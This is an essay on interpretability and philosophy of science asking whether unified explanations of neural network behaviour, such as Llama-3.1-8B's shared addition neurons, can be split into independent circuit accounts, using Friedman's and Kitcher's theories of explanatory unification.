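# Whether unified explanations of neural network behaviour can be split into independent circuit-level accounts

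## What the question is and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in the field usually produce circuit accounts. A circuit account is a claim that certain parts of the network, connected in a certain way, produce one particular behaviour, with a description of what each part does. Researchers mostly write these accounts one behaviour at a time. Philosophers of science have long held that some explanations are good because many different facts follow from a single account. An explanation of a neural network's behaviour can be unified in this sense, and the question is whether a set of separate circuit accounts could replace it without losing anything.

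Addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, is a concrete case. The model usually answers the question "What month is six months after August?" correctly. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in its later layers. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, which might suggest that it moves six steps round a circle of twelve. The model handles weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums in much the same way, and 28 neurons in one layer do the adding in all four cases.

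One description of those 28 neurons is the rule that they add the two inputs, whatever the inputs stand for. Another is a list of what separate clusters of the neurons do. Feucht and colleagues sorted the neurons into these clusters, each of which registers the sum only as a position on a circle of some fixed length, such as 2, 5 or 10. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that 14 sits at the same place as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle of length 5, and that it takes a longer circle to tell them apart. Each entry on the list is therefore a modest claim about a few neurons. Someone who has the whole list but has never heard the rule may be missing nothing, since the list covers every neuron that the rule covers, but no single entry is enough to identify a sum as 14.

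Splitting an explanation might lose some of its *content*, which is everything the explanation commits someone who accepts it to, including predictions about what happens when someone alters the network. A *decomposition* of an explanation replaces it with several accounts that together keep its content and that one can accept separately. Roughly, this means there is evidence that is enough to accept one of them but does not settle the others.

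### What a transformer computes

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Llama needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token position is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

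$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is the total output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of its neurons.

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a mix of their information using those weights. Neurons work within one position. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token a more probable continuation. Each run produces one new token, so a longer text takes many runs.

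The formula expresses a transformer's final state as an exact sum, in which each term belongs to a component, meaning any part that one can alter separately. The terms still depend on each other, because $a_k$ and $m_k$ are functions of the stream as earlier layers left it, so changing an early term also changes the later ones.

A single neuron often responds to several things with no evident connection, so interpretability researchers have turned from neurons to *features*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a component's activations (the values it takes on a given input) that both predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects how the model treats it. This is usually a direction in that space. For example, researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they push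 a model's activations along it, the model starts mentioning the bridge even where it is irrelevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the ambiguity of the word "feature", which some authors use for the pattern inside the network and others for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Here it means the pattern inside the network.

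Directions do not have to line up with neurons, and there can be more directions than neurons. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can fit if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Switching one feature on then registers as −0.5 on each of the others, a disturbance that later components can filter out as long as the features are rarely on together. Both neurons now help represent more than one feature. With thousands of dimensions, a network can fit in far more directions, nearly at right angles to each other, with much less disturbance. Representing more features than there are neurons in this way is called *superposition*. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If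 it holds, researchers have to discover what a network's working parts are, and different methods may give them different lists.

A *circuit* is a set of network components and the connections between them. The components may be attention heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons or features. Nearly all the evidence for circuit accounts comes from altering the network and observing how the logits change.

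### Ablation and activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model completes with "Rome". To find out whether a component matters for this completion, one can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and then run the model again to see whether the logit for "Rome" falls.

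A fall after ablation shows that the component mattered, but not which information it contributed. Its activations also carry the information that the text is in English and about a location, and ablation removes all of this at once. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one component with the saved one. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so if the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component was carrying information about which landmark it is. Lincroft and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower instead of the Louvre. They copy the layer 20 state at the token "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

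Every patching result is about the difference between two particular inputs and does not automatically carry over to others. For example, if one prompt is about the Colosseum's city and the other is about its country, patching finds the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

The effects of removing single components also may not sum to the effect of removing them together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical output that needs only one of two components, A or B. Removing either one leaves the output intact, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. Even a clear effect can be consistent with different explanations of what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore ask researchers to distinguish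 causal relevance from causal role.

### Splitting the network, the explanation or the explanandum

The question "Can we split it up?" is ambiguous until we specify what "it" is. We might split the network into working parts, the explanation into claims, or the explanandum into behaviours. *Explanandum* is the philosophers' word for whatever an explanation is meant to explain. The term goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 model of explanation is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. An explanandum may be a single event, such as Llama's output of "February" on one occasion, or a general regularity, such as the fact that it gets most such questions right.

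Dividing a model by behaviour and dividing it by circuit can give different results. In Llama, adding with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers would ordinarily count as four behaviours, and each can be tested without the others, but the neurons that do the addition are not divided that way. Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state from "6+8=" into prompts about months, and the model tended to output "February". They also patched from "six months after August" into unrelated sums and looked for 14. The model gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, though not a perfectly clean one. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer that adds both plain numbers and numbers represented by variable names, apparently using one addition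 circuit for both.

An explanation can also split into independent claims about a single part of the network. Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated things, say legal citations and the colour blue. An explanation of its activity will include one claim about citations and another about blue, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

Dividing a network into pathways does not necessarily divide the explanation of its behaviour into the same number of claims. In the account that Queloz and Beckmann summarise, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, computes 36 + 59 along two pathways. One yields a rough size, somewhere near 92, and the other uses only the last digits to yield a final 5. Neither result alone gives 95. The explanation also needs a *composition rule*, a statement of how the outputs of several circuits combine. Here the rule is that the output is the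 number that fits both constraints, which is a claim about the two pathways jointly. Much of the dispute is about whether the composition rule can stand as one more separate claim or whether it makes the explanation unified again.

Interpretability research makes a similar distinction between network and explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the relevant part of the network and interpreting what that part does as separate phases. Finding a circuit is a result about the network, and it leaves open how many claims the interpretation will need and how those claims are related.

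### Structure, theory and method

"Unified" also has several meanings. The Llama result concerns one structure inside one network, where different behaviours run through the same neurons. A theory can also be unified in the sense that it covers many networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that two types of network, known as "clock" and "pizza", differ in their low-level workings but carry out the same abstract algorithm for addition that wraps round at a fixed number. This unifies the networks at a level of description above the individual neuron. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where separately trained networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, where they also converge on the same internal representations. They find weak universality better supported by the evidence.

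Another kind of unity is unity of method, where the same technique works on many networks. Activation patching works on any transformer, because any transformer has activations to overwrite. Successful patching studies on a hundred networks would show that patching is widely useful, but not that the networks have anything else in common.

None of these implies the others. One network might have a single addition mechanism that no other network has. Or a theory might predict that every network with a certain kind of training ends up with a *patchwork*, a collection of separate rules that each work for only some inputs. That would be one theory of many networks, with little unity inside any of them. The question about circuit accounts is mainly about structure inside a network. A theory of many networks raises the parallel question of whether a separate account for each network could replace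 it. Unity of method has little bearing on either question.

### What a positive or a negative answer would be

A unified explanation of a network can be split if there is a set of circuit accounts that researchers could accept one by one and that together imply everything the explanation implies, including what it implies about inputs nobody has tried and alterations nobody has made. The unified explanation would then be a convenient shorthand for things researchers could have learned separately.

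If the answer is no, every way of splitting a unified explanation into independent circuit accounts either loses at least one of the explanation's consequences or keeps it only by adding a claim that nobody could accept without already accepting the rest. A researcher who had every circuit account would then still have something to learn about the network.

One successful division is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires ruling out every possible division, and there may be many. Williams and colleagues argue that networks have no single correct decomposition, only better and worse ones for a given purpose. Arithmetic in Llama shows some of this variety. For an instruction-tuned version of the same model, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons in later layers by the last digit of the sum, the tens digit, and whether the sum is odd or even. This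 overlaps with the list of circles (the last digit is a position on the circle of length 10), but the categories differ.

A unified explanation can also omit content that the separate accounts include. The answers that were too high by 100 would surprise someone who knows only that the neurons add. They would be much less surprising to someone who knows the circles Feucht and colleagues found, because the circles' lengths (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle. A fair comparison therefore needs a unified explanation that describes the inner workings as explicitly as the separate accounts do. It is not enough to say that the neurons add, but it might be enough to say that they add using these circles and to explain how the circles combine.

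Finally, the unified explanation may be false of the network, which would leave nothing to decompose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that matches only a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. A table with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has the same outputs as a perfect adder on those inputs, so "it adds" correctly describes the table's outputs but not how it works. Real networks do not always look like simple adders either. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorts the arithmetic neurons of Llama-3-8B into families that respond to ranges of numbers, remainders, digit patterns or exact values. Whether families like these form one procedure or a loose collection of them has to be established for each network before asking whether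 its explanation can be split.

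## Friedman's test of whether a law can be split

Philosophers of science faced an earlier version of this question when they tried to say what it takes for one law of physics to explain another. On Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an explanation is a deduction from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. Hempel and Oppenheim meant this to cover general laws as well as single events. But a law can be deduced from premises that do not explain it. The Boyle-Charles law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and Graham's law relates the speed at which a gas diffuses to the weight of its molecules. If we join the two with "and", the Boyle-Charles law follows from the combined statement but is not explained by it, because the statement only repeats that law alongside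 another one.

Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not deal with explanations of laws. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification*, calls the footnote "notorious" and says that, as far as he knows, Hempel never returned to the problem. The same problem arises for neural networks, because anyone can join circuit accounts with "and". If a unified explanation is more than a list of circuit accounts, a law that covers several facts must differ from a list of those facts.

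Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, discusses the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can deduce from it that gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law. Friedman thinks that if the theory did only this, it would have replaced one brute fact with another. But Graham's law also follows from the theory, and so, within limits, do the heat capacities of gases (how much heat it takes to warm them by a degree). Physicists once had to accept these three facts separately, and now they need to accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws also yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies, so they reduce the number of facts physicists must accept separately outside the study of gases too.

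Friedman claims that this reduction is the essence of scientific explanation. We understand the world better when we have to accept fewer independent phenomena without explanation. On this view, whether a law explains anything depends on how it affects the whole set of accepted laws. The law itself can be as strange and unexplained as the basic facts of quantum mechanics.

### Why it is hard to count laws

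To make this precise, Friedman has to count laws. He represents each regularity by a sentence and supposes that at any time the scientific community accepts a set K of law-like sentences. K also contains every law-like consequence of its members, so it is infinite and no new law can make it smaller. But a new law might reduce the number of *independent* sentences in K.

Suppose we replace the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with the laws of mechanics, treated as one sentence. The number seems to go down. But it also seems to go down if we replace them with one long sentence that joins them all with "and". It is tempting to reply that the long sentence is really several laws, because it is logically equivalent to a set of several. Friedman points out that this is true of every sentence. Take any law S and any weaker claim P that follows from it. Then S is equivalent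 to the pair

$$\{P,\; P \rightarrow S\},$$

where the second member reads "if P then S". From the two together we can deduce S. In the other direction, S implies P by assumption, and it implies the conditional because, in standard logic, a conditional with a true second half is true. By this standard the laws of mechanics are two laws. One is the Boyle-Charles law, and the other is "if gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, then all bodies obey the laws of mechanics".

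The same trick works on explanations of neural networks. Let S be the claim that Llama's 28 neurons add by registering the sum on circles of several lengths, and let P be the part of S about the circle of length 5. Then P and "if P is true, the rest of S is true" together have exactly the same content as S. If having the same content were enough for a split, we could easily split any explanation of any network this way.

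### Independent acceptability

The trouble with "if P then S" is that nobody has a reason to believe it except that they already believe S. Friedman therefore requires more than logical independence. One sentence is *acceptable independently* of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the second. He concedes that he has nothing "very illuminating" to say about this notion, but he gives two conditions that it should satisfy:

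1. No sentence is acceptable independently of something that it entails.
2. A sentence that is acceptable independently of P is also acceptable independently of every sentence that entails P.

Both rest on the assumption that grounds for accepting a sentence are also grounds for accepting whatever follows from it. The converse does not hold. Even if the Boyle-Charles law follows from mechanics, someone can have good grounds for the law without having any for the whole of mechanics.

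Friedman builds the rest of his theory on this notion. A *partition* of a law S is a set of sentences that together are equivalent to S, each of which is acceptable independently of S. A law is *K-atomic* if it has no partition. To count the laws in a set, we find the smallest number of K-atomic sentences that together are equivalent to it. A law *reduces* a set if adding the law to the set makes this number smaller. This can happen because, if the other members all follow from the new law, we no longer have to list them. A law explains one of its independently acceptable consequences if it reduces the set of all such consequences.

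Friedman did not say what makes grounds sufficient. Roche and Sober (2017), in *Explanation = unification?*, propose that evidence is sufficient for a claim when it makes the claim's probability higher than some threshold c, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1. Their toy example has three K-atomic laws, L1, L2 and L3, where L3 entails both L1 and L2. Scientists first have evidence E1, which supports L1, and E2, which supports L2. They later obtain E3, which supports L3. The following probabilities are invented to fit this example, with a threshold of 0.9.

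| Evidence | L1 | L2 | L1 and L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| E2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| E1 and E2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| E3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

E1 is sufficient for L1 but not for L3, so L1 is acceptable independently of L3. L2 is also acceptable independently of L3, by the same reasoning with E2. The set {L1, L2} counts as two laws. If we add L3, we can rewrite the set as L3 alone, which is one law. L3 therefore reduces the set and explains L1 and L2.

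The conjunction "L1 and L2", by contrast, is not K-atomic. E1 is sufficient for L1 and E2 for L2, but neither is sufficient for the conjunction, so L1 and L2 are a partition of it. Adding the conjunction to {L1, L2} leaves the count at two, so it explains neither law, a result Hempel and Oppenheim could not get.

Roche and Sober show that most of this machinery amounts to one requirement. A law reduces the set of its independently acceptable consequences exactly when it is K-atomic and at least two of those consequences are acceptable independently of each other. If the law is not K-atomic, we can divide it into sentences that are already in that set, so adding the law does not reduce the set. Friedman's theory of explanation thus depends on a test of whether a law can be split.

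A partition in Friedman's sense is very close to a decomposition of an explanation into circuit accounts, but Friedman asks that each part be acceptable independently of the whole, while a decomposition needs parts that are acceptable independently of each other. If acceptability is defined by a probability threshold, parts can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose that one experiment gives each of two circuit accounts a probability of 0.92, and their conjunction a probability of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, each account is acceptable independently of the conjunction, even though the experiment does not separate the accounts from each other. Roche and Sober do not think this feature of thresholds, known from the lottery paradox, is a problem for Friedman, who can assume that every sentence in K is above the threshold. It is still a reason to ask for the stronger condition,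 that the parts be acceptable independently of each other, when dividing up a network.

Unification may also reduce the number of independent claims by less than it seems to. Roche and Sober note that to derive the Boyle-Charles law from mechanics we may need a *bridge law*, which connects terms such as "temperature" to the motion of molecules. If each derivation needs its own bridge law, the unified theory could contain more independent sentences than the laws it replaces. The same problem arises with Llama. The rule that its neurons add does not imply that it will answer "February" unless we also say how the model turns months into numbers and back. Weekdays and hours need their own translations. The rule and the three translations make four claims, which is no fewer than the number of behaviours they explain.

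### Kitcher's objection

Philip Kitcher argued in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976) that a law can explain without being K-atomic. His example, as Roche and Sober present it, is the conjunction of the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics, which together explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands adiabatically (without exchanging heat).

The standard derivation shows how the two laws work together. By the first law, a gas that receives no heat must pay for the work it does out of its own energy. If that energy is proportional to temperature, then

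$$n C_V\, dT = -p\, dV,$$

where $p$, $V$ and $T$ are pressure, volume and temperature, $n$ is the amount of gas and $C_V$ is its heat capacity at constant volume. The Boyle-Charles law says that $pV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant. Using it to eliminate the temperature, we find that $pV^{\gamma}$ stays constant during the expansion, with $\gamma = 1 + R/C_V$. We cannot get this result from either law alone.

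There is separate evidence for each of the two laws, so their conjunction has a partition, and Friedman's theory implies that the conjunction explains nothing. Roche and Sober accept that this refutes the theory as Friedman stated it. Kitcher kept the idea of unification and developed it in terms of patterns of argument, in most detail in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989).

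Kitcher's example shows that Friedman was wrong to think that only unsplittable laws explain, but not that he was wrong about which laws can be split. If anything, it is a good model of a successful decomposition, since we can accept each law on its own evidence and then derive something from the pair that neither could give us alone. The two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition look similar, because neither gives the sum alone. But the two gas laws are about the same quantities, so we can combine them with algebra, whereas the rule for combining the two pathways is a further fact about the network that researchers have to test.

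Roche and Sober think Friedman's core idea can survive Kitcher's objection, and repair the theory with a stricter notion of entailment. X *relevantly entails* Y if X entails Y and no non-logical term in X is idle. A term is idle if Y would still follow whichever term of the same kind we put in its place. For example, "F, and if F then G" relevantly entails G, because the deduction fails if we replace any one of the letters. But "F and G" does not relevantly entail F, because we could replace G with anything. In the repaired theory, a law explains only what it relevantly entails, and it has to reduce the set of independently acceptable sentences that it relevantly entails.

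No conjunction can now explain its own conjuncts, since deriving one never requires the other. Kitcher's conjunction can explain adiabatic expansion, because the derivation uses both laws. However, the conjunction still counts as two laws, so it reduces the number of laws only if it has at least three suitable consequences. Roche and Sober have to assume that there are two more besides adiabatic expansion. If there were none, the repaired theory would imply that the two laws do not explain adiabatic expansion, even though the derivation would be the same. This seems wrong, and it suggests that whether a derivation explains something and whether it reduces the number of laws are different questions.

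### Splitting a law by cases

Wesley Salmon's objection is more serious for anyone who wants to use Friedman's test on a network, because it is about K-atomicity itself. He doubted that there are any K-atomic laws, or at least any that could plausibly be fundamental. Salmon takes Newton's law of gravitation as his example and divides it into three:

- The law holds between two bodies when both are of astronomical size. The motions of the planets and the moon support this.
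- It holds when one body is of astronomical size and the other is smaller. Newton's apple supports this, along with everything else that Galileo's law of falling bodies covers.
- It holds when both bodies are smaller than that. The evidence is Henry Cavendish's experiment with a torsion balance, which measures the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

Together the three claims are equivalent to Newton's law, and each has its own evidence. We can divide any law of the form "all F are G" in the same way, by picking some property H and splitting the law into "everything that is both F and H is G" and "everything that is F but not H is G". If we can examine cases of both kinds, we can find evidence for each half.

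Friedman replied in a letter that Salmon published in 1989 and that Roche and Sober quote. He wrote that in general our only ground for accepting the two halves is that they follow from "all F are G", in which case they are not a partition. But if we have tested each half directly, the general law does not explain them and is "just a summary of what we already know".

Roche and Sober point out that this reply is inconsistent with Friedman's own theory. Friedman says that the general law explains the two halves when they have no independent support. But by his definition, a law can explain only consequences that are acceptable independently of it, so it does not explain the halves in that case. If the halves do have independent support, the law is not K-atomic, so it does not explain them either. His definition therefore implies that a general law can never explain the two halves into which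 someone divides it.

Salmon responded that Friedman's reply makes K-atomicity unacceptably subjective, and the history of Newton's law illustrates why. Cavendish carried out his experiment in the 1790s, more than a century after Newton published the law. For much of the time in between, people believed that two small objects attract each other mainly because the general law implied it. By Friedman's test, the law could not then be split in Salmon's way. Cavendish's experiment, which confirmed the law, made the split possible.

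We can divide the rule that Llama's neurons add in the same way into claims about months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which researchers can test separately. To cover everything the rule implies, the list also needs a claim about every other kind of input. Until someone tests another kind, the only reason to accept that last claim is the rule itself, so by Friedman's test the list is not yet a partition of the rule. It could become one as soon as someone tests the model on another kind of input, such as musical notes.

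### Evidence that someone has and evidence that someone could have

Roche and Sober turn this worry into a general objection. They imagine two situations in which scientists accept the same laws L1, L2 and L3. In the first, there is separate evidence for each law, as in the table above. In the second, the only evidence is E3, which is sufficient for L3 and therefore also for L1 and L2. Friedman's theory implies that L3 explains L1 in the first situation but not in the second, because there L1 has no independent support. Whether L3 explains L1 therefore depends on the evidence scientists have, even though the laws and the logical relations between them are the same in both situations.

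Friedman has a partial defence. He distinguishes psychological notions, which involve people's beliefs, from subjective ones, which vary from person to person. Rational belief is psychological but not subjective, because if some evidence makes it rational to believe a sentence, it does so for everyone who has that evidence. He could likewise say that independent acceptability depends on evidence, but that anyone with the same evidence should reach the same verdict.

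This answers the objection that explanation would be a matter of taste, but not the objection about the twins, who differ in their evidence and not their tastes. Roche and Sober hold that evidence should affect only whether we are justified in *believing* that L3 explains L1. One reason is that causes existed long before scientists found evidence of them, and one event could explain another without anyone knowing it. They also note that scientists can explain one law by deriving it from another without mentioning the evidence for either. Friedman might appeal to the evidence of the scientific community as a whole, but communities also acquire evidence in different ways, and some members may be in the first situation while others are in the second.

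The objection also has some force for neural networks. Suppose two laboratories have copies of the same model, and one has tested two of its circuits separately while the other has tested only the whole model. It would be strange if the explanation of the model's behaviour could be split in the first laboratory but not in the second.

An obvious remedy is to consider what evidence there could be, rather than what evidence anyone has. On this version, S is acceptable independently of Q if some possible evidence, and some way of assigning probabilities, would put S above the threshold and leave Q at or below it. The twins now get the same verdict. Unfortunately, Roche and Sober prove that S is then acceptable independently of Q whenever S does not entail Q. In that case, S can be true while Q is false, and some possible evidence would make a person certain of this. She would then give S probability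 1 and Q probability 0.

Every law can therefore be split. Neither half of a split by cases entails the whole law, so each half is acceptable independently of it. Laws that do not have the form "all F are G" can also be split. If M1 and M2 are law-like claims, exactly one of which must be true, then any law L is equivalent to the pair "L or M1" and "L or M2", and neither of these entails L. The pair {P, if P then S} also passes the test, although Friedman introduced independent acceptability to exclude it. No law is then K-atomic, so his theory implies that no law explains anything.

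Roche and Sober also try a version that requires evidence to raise a claim's probability as well as put it above the threshold. This version is worse, because any two claims that are not logically equivalent count as independently acceptable. A law would then be acceptable independently of its own consequences, which violates the first of Friedman's two conditions.

A reviewer of Roche and Sober's paper suggested blocking the split by cases by counting only consequences without idle terms as parts of a law. In "everything that is both F and H is G", the term H is idle, since "all F are G" would entail the same sentence with any other property in place of H. Roche and Sober find this ad hoc, because it is not clear why a special kind of entailment should settle how to count sentences. They add that a natural variant, which also requires the law to relevantly entail each part, might treat "Boyle-Charles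 and Galileo" as a single law. Their objection to the first version seems too quick, because it is reasonable to ask that the parts of an explanation contain no idle additions. Ken Gemes had already proposed in 1994 that Friedman should define K-atomicity in terms of *content parts*, a narrower class than consequences. But excluding idle terms cannot be the whole answer for neural networks. A network might handle months and weekdays with different neurons, and a researcher may want to know about that kind of division by type of input.

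### What remains of the test

It is easy to find claims that together have the same content as an explanation. So if a set of circuit accounts jointly implies everything a unified explanation implies, that alone is weak evidence that anyone has split the explanation in an interesting way. It is harder to define independent support for the accounts. If only existing evidence counts, the verdict can change with every new experiment, and if any imaginable evidence counts, the explanation can always be split. Roche and Sober leave open that another definition could do better.

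A little probability theory suggests where one might look. Because S entails P, the probability of "if P then S" is

$$p(P \rightarrow S) = p(S) + p(\text{not-}P).$$

The conditional is more probable than S by exactly the probability that P is false, so any support it has beyond the support for S is doubt about P, the other member of the pair. The Boyle-Charles law and Graham's law are not related like this, and neither are the two halves of a split by cases. A chemist can become nearly certain of one gas law without becoming less confident of the other. We could therefore exclude the trivial pair by requiring that evidence for one part need not count against another. This also excludes "L or M1" and "L or M2", since the first is more probable than L only to the extent that M1 might be true without L, in which case the second is false. It does not exclude Salmon's division of Newton's law.

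For a neural network, we could also count only the evidence that researchers could get by altering the network in ways open to them, whether or not they have done so yet. Two laboratories with copies of the same model could then draw on the same possible experiments, but they could still disagree about what the results support, because that depends on what else they believe. Suppose a researcher shows that Llama's 28 neurons add correctly when the inputs are months. If she has no idea which neurons the model uses for weekdays, she learns little about weekdays. If she already knows that it uses the same 28, she has fairly good evidence about weekdays too, and it is no longer clear that the claims about months and weekdays have independent support.

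## Kitcher's argument patterns and the dispute over neural networks

Friedman's account required him to count laws, but it is hard to say when one law is really two. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, kept the idea that science explains by reducing what we must accept as brute fact, but he counted patterns of argument instead of laws. He developed the theory further in 1989. On his account, an explanation is a derivation, a sequence of statements that shows how a conclusion follows from premises. Derivations about different things can follow the same pattern, and we understand more when a few patterns cover many facts.

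### A pattern worked in full

To state a pattern, Kitcher starts with *schematic sentences*, in which dummy letters replace some of the non-logical words. An example is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where "homozygous" means having two copies of the same allele (a version of a gene). *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter. Here, the name of an allele must replace A and the name of a trait must replace P. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a *classification* specifies which sentences are premises and how the others follow from them.

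The pattern Kitcher finds in the genetics of 1900 is, slightly shortened:

1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The individuals in the family tree have such-and-such pairs of alleles.
4. An individual passes each of its two alleles to a given offspring with probability ½.
5. The expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring of each cross is D.
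6. The expected distribution of traits among them is E.

Lines 1 to 4 are premises. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by probability theory, and line 6 follows from lines 5 and 2.

Suppose A is the allele for round peas, a is the allele for wrinkled ones, and we cross two plants that are both Aa. The expected proportions are

$$AA: \tfrac14, \qquad Aa: \tfrac12, \qquad aa: \tfrac14,$$

so three quarters of the resulting peas should be round. If we fill in the same lines with two healthy people who each carry one allele for cystic fibrosis, we get a one-in-four chance that a child of theirs has the disease.

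Later geneticists kept revising the pattern. They extended it to many genes at once and added a premise that different genes pass to offspring independently. This is false of genes that are close together on a chromosome, so they replaced the premise with a blank for the probability that applies to each pair of genes. The ½ in line 4 later became a blank too, because some alleles get into more than half of the offspring. By then the pattern covered more cases than before but contained hardly any general law about how genes are transmitted. Kitcher concludes that knowing a theory means mastering its patterns, which is why a student can recite Newton's laws and still fail the exercises at the end of the chapter.

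We could also write the account of addition in Llama as a pattern. The model turns its two inputs into numbers x and y, certain neurons compute x + y, and later layers turn the sum into a member of class C, which the model outputs. C can be months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. In Llama the same 28 neurons do the adding for all four classes, but the pattern does not require this. If each class had its own neurons, the four derivations would still share a pattern, just as the derivations about peas and people do, and researchers could establish the premises of each derivation separately. So an explanation can be unified in Kitcher's sense and still split easily into independent circuit accounts.

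### How to choose between sets of patterns

Like Friedman, Kitcher uses K for the set of statements that a scientific community accepts. The *explanatory store*, E(K), is the set of derivations that best unifies K. To find it, we consider sets of valid derivations that lead from some members of K to others. For each set, we look for the patterns that generate it most economically, and we compare the resulting sets of patterns. A set of patterns unifies more the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more *stringent* those patterns are.

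Stringency is how tightly a pattern restricts the arguments that fit it, both in their logical form and in the words they use. It ranges from no restriction, where any argument fits, to complete restriction, where only one argument fits and the "pattern" is just that argument. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and conclusions, and he accepts that there may sometimes be no set of patterns that is definitely best.

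Kitcher also requires people to apply their patterns consistently. If someone uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars, she must also count a derivation of the path of Venus as explanatory when it fits the same pattern and she accepts its premises. Since the derivation is valid, accepting its premises already commits her to its conclusion about where Venus goes. The consistency requirement only adds a commitment to the claim that the derivation explains that path.

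For a network, too, a full list of the derivations and their premises implies everything that the pattern and those premises together imply. The pattern predicts nothing about a new kind of input, such as musical notes, without the added premise that the network converts notes into numbers and sends them to the adding neurons. The rule that the neurons add whatever the inputs stand for does imply something about new inputs, so it has content that the pattern lacks.

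### Spurious unification

Kitcher's 1981 paper discusses an obvious way to cheat at unification. Consider the argument "God wants it to be the case that P; whatever God wants is the case; so P." If P can be any accepted statement, this one pattern yields everything we believe. Kitcher's test is to loosen the filling instructions so that they admit any expression of the same grammatical kind. If the pattern would then yield any sentence at all, as this one would, the unification is spurious.

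Victor Gijsbers, in *Why Unification is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation* (2007), argues that the problem is deeper, because Kitcher's criterion implies that every statement explains itself. We can replace any pattern with "α, so α", where α must be one of the original pattern's conclusions. The new pattern has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, because it allows no more substitutions than the original. If we replace every pattern in the store this way, we lose no unifying power, but the new patterns explain nothing.

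Kitcher's test would also exclude "α, so α", since this pattern yields any sentence once we loosen the restriction on α. But the pattern "God wants x to be F; whatever God wants is the case; so x is F" would pass. However freely we choose the name and the predicate, it yields only sentences of the form "x is F", never a conditional or a general law. A stricter test that rejected every pattern that could yield all sentences of its conclusion's form would exclude good patterns too. One of Kitcher's own examples, from Darwinian biology, explains why two groups of organisms share a trait by saying that a common ancestor had it, that it is heritable and that it stayed stable in both lineages. If we allow any names and predicates in this pattern, we can derive that any two groups share any property.

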